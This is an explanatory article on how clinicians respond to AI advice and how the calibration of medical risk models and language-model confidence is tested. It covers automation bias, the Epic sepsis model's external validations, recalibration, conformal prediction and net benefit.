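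*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is plausible, and it would make language models riskier than image prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell's students could open the drug reference directly from the alert and still left out the safe drug in nearly two thirds of cases with a false alert.

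Earlier accuracy probably builds trust, but none of these experiments tested it properly. Dratsch and colleagues gave every radiologist ten correct suggestions first, so they had no comparison group whose first ten included errors. The physicians in the first Vinas experiment had no record of accuracy to go on and followed the labels anyway. Neither how reliable they thought the program was nor how they felt about AI in general predicted how many patients they treated.

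Of the factors that might lead clinicians to follow a wrong answer, inexperience has the best support. The evidence includes the Dratsch results and *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), in which ear specialists and residents diagnosed images of the eardrum before and after seeing a program's answer. When they disagreed with the program, professors changed to its answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. Junior residents were also bad at choosing when to reject the program's answer. They were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it, compared with 11 of 26 for the professors.

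But experienced doctors also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined how doctors used AI to look for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon their own correct decision even when the AI agreed with it. Experience seems to make doctors more independent of the program, which helps them avoid its errors but also makes them less likely to benefit from its correct advice.

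Clinicians may follow wrong advice from a person as readily as from a machine. *Do as AI say* (Gaube et al., 2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice on chest X-rays, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups. The study used only eight cases, and its participants were mostly less experienced physicians, but it suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is the ordinary habit of believing a consultant. The main difference is that a program can mislead many more doctors with the same error.

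### When the software is switched off

A doctor who relies on a program may also do worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

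In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported results from four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect polyps during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

The study's design is too weak to prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, though many people have taken it as proof. Sánchez lists the main objections. Nobody assigned doctors to use the software or not, the periods were short, and the patients, the season or something else could have changed between them. A comparison with centres that never got the software would have revealed such a trend, but there was none. Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skills and searched less carefully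 because they were used to having help, which they could reverse as soon as they knew about it.

The fall is probably also more uncertain than its published confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points implies. Treating all 1,443 examinations as independent gives almost exactly the same interval, but only 19 doctors did them. If a few of those doctors changed a lot and the rest hardly at all, the result is a poor guide to what would happen with 19 others.

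In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, similar software raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 points while it was on. If the 6-point loss without the software is real, a doctor who gains 9 points with it would need to use it in more than 40% of examinations to raise their overall detection rate. With a 14-point gain, the threshold is 30%. These thresholds are rough because the numbers come from different hospitals, but they suggest that the loss would matter most where doctors have the software only some of the time, or where it fails.

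### How good must the program be?

The same kind of arithmetic shows when a program that misleads doctors is still worth having. Take some invented figures. Doctors are right in 75% of cases unaided, 85% when the program gives right advice and 40% when it gives wrong advice. Right advice therefore gains 10 points and wrong advice loses 35. The program helps on average if it is right more often than

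loss / (loss + gain) = 35 / (35 + 10) = 78%

If the program is right in 90 cases out of 100, the doctors will be right in 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40 = 80.5 of them, compared with 75 without the program. If it is right in only 70, they will be right in 71.5, which is worse than they would do alone, even though the program looks nearly as accurate as they are.

Automation bias persists even when average accuracy improves. With the 90% program, right advice adds nine correct diagnoses per 100 patients, but wrong advice leads clinicians to misdiagnose 3.5 patients they would have diagnosed correctly without the program.

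The study of ear images found a pattern like this. Over 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the program's answer and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the program had agreed with the correct diagnosis, so at most 13 of the losses came from following bad advice. Where the program was wrong and the clinician had started with a different answer, the clinician switched to the program's answer 16 times and rejected it at least 33 times. They followed bad advice in up to a third of these disagreements and still did far better with the program than without it. (Some of the changes may have come from simply looking at the image again.)

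How often the software must be right to prevent as many errors as it causes depends heavily on which errors are counted. In Lyell's experiment, correct alerts cut missed dangerous orders by 41 percentage points and faulty ones added 29, so on that measure the software breaks even when it is right in 41% of cases. Correct alerts hardly changed how often students left out a safe drug, while false ones added 57 points, so on that measure it must be right about 96% of the time. Counting both errors equally gives 67%. A hospital worried mainly about dangerous prescriptions could therefore accept software that a hospital worried about untreated patients should refuse. These percentages come from an experiment in which every patient had a dangerous order. Most patients on a real ward have none, so false alarms would matter more there.

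A hospital can get more benefit from the program without changing it. If doctors in the invented example learned to catch more of the program's mistakes, raising their own accuracy from 40% to 60% when its advice was wrong, the break-even point would drop from 78% to 60%. But the calculation always requires the program's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, which may be well below its accuracy in the developer's tests.

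## How is the calibration of a risk model tested, and why does it fail in new hospitals?

Developers usually measure a risk model's accuracy on their own patients. To find out whether the model is calibrated for its patients, a hospital has to compare the model's probabilities with what happened to them. If the model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the predicted outcome. Statisticians have several ways to make this comparison, and the stricter ones catch errors that the easier ones miss.

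### Four tests, from the easiest to the strictest

The easiest test compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. The Salt Lake City group applied it to its heart program in 1963. A model can pass this test even if its predicted risks are much too high for the sickest patients and too low for everyone else.

The second test catches that error. It uses log odds, the scale on which Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones added up their weights of evidence. The analyst fits a straight line to the new patients' outcomes:

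log odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log odds stated by the model

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. To see whether the risks are too high or too low overall, the analyst fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept, which is negative if the model overestimates risk.

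Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk of narrowed heart arteries in patients with chest pain. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When the model was tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration intercept was −1.04, so the true odds were on average about a third of the predicted odds. The calibration slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were also too extreme.

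The third test is a smoothed calibration curve, which replaces the separate points of a reliability diagram with a continuous line. Unlike a straight line, it can show that a model is right for low and high risks but wrong in between. One suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, so a hospital where 3% of patients have the outcome needs records of about 6,700 patients.

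The fourth test repeats the comparison within subgroups, such as men and women or different age groups. Overestimates in one group and underestimates in another can cancel out in the curve for all patients. But each subgroup needs its own 200 patients with the outcome, and few hospitals have that many for a rare condition.

### Why developers neglected these tests

Van Calster and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers assessed calibration far less often than discrimination. They blamed this partly on a failure to notice that a model can rank patients well and still give unreliable risks. Testing a model on the patients used to build it also hides poor calibration, because the average predicted risk automatically matches the observed rate in those patients. A model can fail this comparison, the easiest test of calibration, only on other patients.

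Reviews from 2026 suggest that studies still often leave out calibration. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit, even when they claim to have tested a model on outside patients. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* cites an earlier review of kidney models, which found that calibration was seldom reported. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* points out that calibration is checked even less often after a hospital has started using a model.

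### Two popular measures that mislead

Many studies that report calibration use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, compares the expected and observed number of outcomes in each group, and combines the differences into a single p-value. A small p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences.

The result depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for one group, and 26% of them have the outcome. With 100 patients, the group adds (26 − 20)² / 16 = 2.25 to the test statistic, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 patients, it adds 22.5, which chance almost never would, although the model's error is six percentage points in both cases. The p-value also does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using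 the test.

Researchers still use p-values to judge calibration. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of diabetes in pregnancy in which researchers judged three models well calibrated because their p-values were above 0.05. The review also describes a calibration slope of 1.567 in another study as a sign of severe overestimation, but a slope above 1 means that the predicted risks are not extreme enough.

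Expected calibration error, or ECE, is more common in machine learning. The analyst again sorts patients into groups, takes the gap between predicted and observed risk in each one, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The answer is a size rather than a p-value, but it can make a dangerous error look small. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a risk of 2% when 1% have the condition, and gives another 100 patients 50% when 30% have it:

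ECE = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

The model's average error is only three points, but it is wrong by 20 points for the patients a doctor is most likely to treat. The average error can also change with the number of groups the analyst chooses.

### Why a model fails somewhere else

The simplest cause of poor calibration in a new hospital is a difference in how common the condition is. Suppose developers build a model where 10% of patients have the condition, and a hospital uses it where only 5% do. If the findings are equally strong evidence of the condition in both places, Bayes' rule implies that the model's odds should all be multiplied by (5/95) / (10/90) = 0.47. A predicted risk of 20% should then be 11%. The calibration slope is still 1, but the intercept is −0.75.

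A hospital can't rely on this calculation alone. In Innsbruck, 44% of the patients had narrowed arteries, compared with 31% of those used to build the model. Based on prevalence alone, the model should have underestimated their risk, but it overestimated it.

Another cause is overfitting, in which a model with too many inputs for the number of patients fits chance patterns in their data. These patterns don't hold in new patients, so the predicted risks are too extreme and the calibration slope is below 1.

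Hospitals also measure and record things differently. Two laboratories may use different test kits for the same substance. One hospital's staff may enter billing codes for a disease more freely than another's, which changes its recorded frequency even if the patients are the same. Treatments also change over time. European fertility clinics, for example, now transfer fewer embryos at once, which can make an older model's predictions of live births wrong.

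Calibration is hardest to judge when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of organ failure without treatment, and doctors treat them all and prevent half of the cases. Only 15 patients have organ failure, so the model seems to overestimate the risk twofold. If the hospital then lowers the model's estimate to 15%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and 30 in every 100 will have organ failure again.

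A prediction can also seem accurate because clinicians acted on it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a model that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who therefore receive palliative care instead of treatment meant to cure them. Their deaths then appear to confirm the prediction.

### Drift over time

A model can also lose its calibration over time in the hospitals where it was developed. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage that began in hospital. They used data from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested the models on patients from the next nine years.

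All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their discrimination hardly changed, with an AUROC of around 0.75. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) note that the share of patients with kidney damage fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. Meanwhile, the patients became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. The models probably gave such patients higher risks, so their estimates would have risen while the real rate fell.

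The same paper describes a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. A surgeon who compared her results with EuroSCORE in 2011 would have seemed excellent even if she was worse than average.

It is unclear whether any type of model resists drift best. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers the veterans' data, reports that random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than regression models. But the 2025 review cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a slope of about 1 on later patients, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

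Davis and colleagues recommended updating a model when its calibration changes quickly, not only once or twice a year. An annual check could have come too late during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a widely used sepsis model issued more alerts in the pandemic's early months and probably disrupted care.

### How the Epic sepsis model spread

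Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the record software used by more than half of US hospitals, built a logistic regression model to warn of sepsis. It built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

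By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the company's sepsis prediction model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's description of the score as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis". Epic's documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic did not charge for the model. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises an investigation by the news site STAT that found Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms and other features. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary. Hospitals that joined had to use a sepsis model, but it could be another company's or their own.

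### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, using an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

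The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures, and calibration was also poor. The model issued alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, which gave it a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors re-examining patients at every alert would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one whose sepsis would begin within four hours.

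The model was most useful when it flagged patients whom doctors had not treated in time, which it did in 183 cases. These were 7% of all patients with sepsis, though news reports often gave the figure as 7% of the patients doctors had missed. About 40% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also did not get antibiotics in time, so doctors were late with roughly 870 patients in total. The model flagged about a fifth of those, but they made up only one in 38 of all the patients it flagged.

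### Epic's reply, and what the model had learned

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should and that an alert threshold of 6 was low. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's argument that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms. Epic also said that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, and that customers could see its full formula.

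The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts, but it cannot explain the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Raising the threshold would also have increased the proportion of patients with sepsis who were missed, which was already 67%.

Epic had better evidence from hospitals that used the model. It said that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health in South Carolina and by 7% at Yale after they introduced it. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. If alerts lead doctors to record more mild cases as sepsis, the death rate among sepsis patients falls even if care does not improve.

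Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says this definition wasn't clinically meaningful, though Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. A model built on this definition learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. The inputs to Epic's model also included antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect an infection.

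A later Michigan study tested this explanation by removing the predictions the model made after doctors had begun to act. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

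The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

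Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. It outperformed the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers found the alert score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
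|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first version to second version (range across sites) | 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92 | | | |
| AUROC, second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

An alert threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. The figures also exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the scores in that period.

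As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

The new score is still not a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They ran a locally trained copy of the model at nine Massachusetts hospitals, without showing the results to doctors, and found that 11.4% of patients who scored 9 or more had sepsis.

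Their study also shows that calibrating a sepsis model requires first choosing a definition of sepsis. Of the same 198,494 encounters, 2.9% involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, 2.0% by the one US health officials use for surveillance, and 1.2% by one based on hospital quality rules. A score calibrated to Sepsis-3 would overstate the rate of sepsis under the quality-rules definition more than twofold.

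Dutta and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. Only 2.9% of patients had sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have had an error of 0, even though it couldn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

Epic partly solved the problem of a model that follows doctors' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, another test for sepsis, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75, still well above the 0.5 expected by chance. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make its own prediction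 count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived.

### One patient, hundreds of predictions

When a warning system updates every 15 minutes, evaluators must also decide whether to count patients or individual predictions. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston.

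The researchers first counted each stay once, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one at an alert score of 25. They then tested how well each hour's score predicted whether sepsis would begin in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

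The second result is closer to what a nurse sees, because the first ignores false alerts earlier in the stay for patients who later had sepsis. But the second test is harsh because it compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and a model that correctly assigns higher risk to those early hours scores no better for it. Wong and colleagues also counted individual predictions, but used locally tuned models, and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours.

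Tuttle and colleagues also found that the share of alerted patients who had sepsis varied with age. Among patients who scored 25 or more, 23% of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with 14% of those over 69. The first figure is uncertain because only 54 patients in the younger group had sepsis in total.

### Correcting the probabilities

A hospital that has fitted an intercept and slope to its own patients can use the same line to correct the model's future predictions. Suppose the intercept is −0.5 and the slope is 0.7:

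| Stated risk | Log odds | × 0.7, then − 0.5 | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.47 | 19% |
| 5% | −2.94 | −2.56 | 7% |

The correction lowers risks above about 16% and raises those below it. It cannot improve the AUROC, so if the model ranks patients badly in the new hospital, the hospital has to refit the whole model, which takes more data. A hospital with few records may be able to correct only the intercept.

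Machine-learning researchers use the name Platt scaling for a correction with an intercept and slope. Isotonic regression is more flexible and replaces the straight line with a series of upward steps, but it needs data from more patients.

Temperature scaling is simpler than either. It divides a neural network's raw scores by a single number, called the temperature, before they are converted into probabilities. Developers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit cases they did not use for training. The method became popular after 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks for classifying images were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident.

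With two possible diagnoses, a temperature of 2 halves the log odds, so it takes the square root of the odds. A stated 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and a stated 20% (odds of 0.25) becomes 33% (odds of 0.5). Temperature scaling here multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds no intercept, so it moves every probability towards 50%, or away from it if the temperature is below 1. It suits a network whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions, but it can't correct a model that overestimates a rare disease in everyone.

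The 2025 review describes a more recent medical use of temperature scaling, in a tree-based model for detecting type 1 diabetes. After scaling, the model's calibration intercept was close to 0 and its slope was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.02. Language models' stated confidence raises further difficulties because it may be only a phrase in an answer.

### A list of diagnoses with a guarantee

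Conformal prediction gives the doctor a list of diagnoses that includes the right one in a chosen share of patients, such as 90%, rather than correcting the probability of each diagnosis. The "split" version sets aside some patients whose data were not used to build the model.

Suppose a hospital has 99 such patients and knows their diagnoses. It scores each patient by subtracting the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1, so a probability of 70% produces a score of 0.3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cut-off, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the program will list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient with a 60% probability of appendicitis, 25% of non-specific pain and less than 15% of anything else, it will list appendicitis and non-specific pain.

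If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms, and their lists include the right diagnosis 95% of the time. The other 100 have unusual symptoms, and their lists include it only 45% of the time. The overall figure is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, but the doctor of a patient with unusual symptoms would be wrong to rely on it. A list with a single diagnosis also doesn't mean that the diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right.

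The 90% is also an average over the sets of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn. With any one set, the true share will typically be within about three points of 90%. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes, so using another hospital's cut-off is no safer than using its alert score.

### When does a wrong probability change the treatment?

A wrong probability can mislead a patient even if it doesn't affect treatment. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples who get false hope because a model overestimates their chance of having a baby after fertility treatment. A wrong probability changes the treatment only if the stated and true risks are on opposite sides of the threshold for action. In the recalibration example, the drop from 90% to 74% makes no difference to a doctor who treats everyone above 10%, but the much smaller drop from 20% to 19% reverses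 the decision of a doctor who treats at 20% or above.

Net benefit measures whether a model's errors matter for decisions. It counts the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = correct selections − unnecessary selections × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Analysts usually divide the result by the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, the penalty is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, because a doctor who acts at that threshold accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

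At this threshold, the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours selected 414 women with cancer and 164 without it for advanced surgery. Its net benefit was 414 − 164/9, or about 396. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have scored 434 − 460/9, or about 383, and giving it to none would have scored zero. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using the model was therefore equivalent to treating about 13 more cancers with no increase in unnecessary operations. The version with every probability divided by 100 would have a net benefit of zero, far worse than advanced surgery for everyone.

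Less extreme errors also reduce net benefit. At a 20% threshold, NICE Framingham selected 96 more men per 1,000 for treatment than QRISK2 did. If the true risk of these men averaged 14%, about 13 of them would have had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and 83 would not. The penalty at this threshold is a quarter for each man treated unnecessarily, so treating all 96 would change the net benefit by 13 − 83/4, a loss of about 8 per 1,000 men.

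Because doctors disagree about thresholds, analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, called a decision curve. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used these curves to follow several models over time. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models changed, but their usefulness for decisions did not. A hospital that finds calibration drift should therefore check whether the drift moves patients across the threshold before paying for a new model.

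The calculation is less reliable for alerts that repeat. It normally counts one decision per patient, so a false alarm is given the same weight whether a nurse sees it once or ten times. Tuttle and colleagues' results would look much better with six false alerts for each true one than with 24, though both figures describe the same model in the same hospitals.

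## Can language models tell doctors how sure they are?

A risk model gives a probability, which a hospital can check against its own patients and correct. A language model gives text. It builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities describe which words tend to follow the text so far, not which disease the patient has. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, put the warning in their subtitle: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". (Pre-test probability is another name for the prior.)

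Even for the wording, there is no one obvious way to combine the token probabilities into a single number. Suppose a model writes a diagnosis in five tokens, with a probability of 10% for the first and 95% for each of the other four. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.1 × 0.95⁴, or 8%. The average of the token probabilities is 78%. Their geometric mean, which *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* uses, is 61%.

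*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity". The model wrote the term in five pieces. The first, "Ant", had a low probability, but the rest followed from it almost automatically, so the average probability was 75%.

A diagnosis can also have several names. If a model would write "heart attack" 40% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 35% of the time, the two figures have to be added to show that it gives this diagnosis in 75% of its answers. Even that total measures only how often the model would give the diagnosis, not how often such patients have it.

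### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model, takes little extra computation and gives the doctor a number that needs no explanation, but the model generates that number as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer.

For *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested nine models in 2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination and asked each to state its confidence in its answers. The models' typical confidence ranged from 90 to 100, and the numbers they gave were nearly always multiples of five. GPT-3.5 typically gave 100, but about 60% of its answers were right. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with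 an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Reading the token probabilities

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so researchers can read the probability of that one token and avoid the trouble with long or varied wording. Bentegeac and colleagues did this for the same questions. The AUROC rose for every model, to between 0.70 and 0.87. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% below it. (The researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off on the same questions, which flatters it a little.)

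Despite the better ranking, the probabilities were not trustworthy as they stood. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. Since it answered 89% of the questions correctly, assigning 89% confidence to every answer would also have scored 0.10.

This method needs no extra runs, but the company that owns the model has to release the probabilities. Claude and Gemini did not offer them in 2024, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails* (2026). Where they could compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities, the two sometimes differed greatly. When the researchers removed the right answer from the questions, Llama 3 stated an average confidence of 97%, but the average token probability of its chosen option was 28%, barely above the 25% of an even split among four options.

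One hybrid method uses the token probabilities of the stated confidence figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that averages over the possible first digits after "0.", weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 9 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 83%, although the model would most likely print a figure starting with 0.9.

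### Asking several times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The third method is to ask repeatedly and measure the agreement. Here are five invented answers for each of two patients:

| | Patient with chest pain | Patient with fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Heart attack | Influenza |
| Answer 2 | Myocardial infarction | Flu |
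| Answer 3 | Pulmonary embolism | Influenza |
| Answer 4 | Acute myocardial infarction | Seasonal influenza |
| Answer 5 | Pericarditis | Flu |
| Largest group with one meaning | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Consistency score | 60% | 100% |
| Actual disease | Heart attack | Malaria |

No two answers for the first patient have the same wording, so scoring by exact wording would give 20%. Grouping the answers by meaning puts three of them together. A measure called semantic entropy uses all the groups, not just the largest. It multiplies each group's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Semantic entropy is 0.95 for the first patient's answers and 0 for the second patient's, where 0 means complete agreement.

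The second patient shows the method's main weakness, since agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, not whether it is correct. Ren and colleagues describe a model that kept answering "flu" for a patient with only vague symptoms such as fever, when a cold or pneumonia would have fitted just as well. They blame the model's bias towards common diseases, which asking 50 times would not correct.

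Five answers are also a small sample. A model that says "influenza" 80% of the time will give five matching answers in about a third of attempts (0.8⁵ = 0.33). More answers make the score steadier but take more computing. An early example, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), used 41 answers to each question from the model Flan-PaLM. When the researchers set aside the 45% of questions with the least consistent answers, the model got 82.5% of the rest right.

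### No method wins everywhere

Early medical work on models from 2023 and 2024 favoured sampling. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Gao and colleagues, cites Savage and colleagues' finding that agreement between sampled answers could be used to estimate uncertainty. It adds that Savage and colleagues used question-answering tasks, which differ from real health records.

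Later comparisons give less consistent results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three general studies that reached three different conclusions about which method is better, and shows that the ranking can change depending on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers. For questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence in small models but required more computation, and that no prompt wording helped consistently.

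Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence on 583 cases, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. In two sets of conversations between doctors and patients, the model's stated confidence was best at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones. It did poorly on case reports adapted from examination questions, where sampling did best.

They also revealed each case in six steps, from 1% of the information to all of it. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with its accuracy, with correlations of 0.98 or more. Such high correlations don't show that the confidence was well calibrated. Confidence that rose from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could produce the same correlation, yet be far too high at every step.

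### Has overconfidence shrunk?

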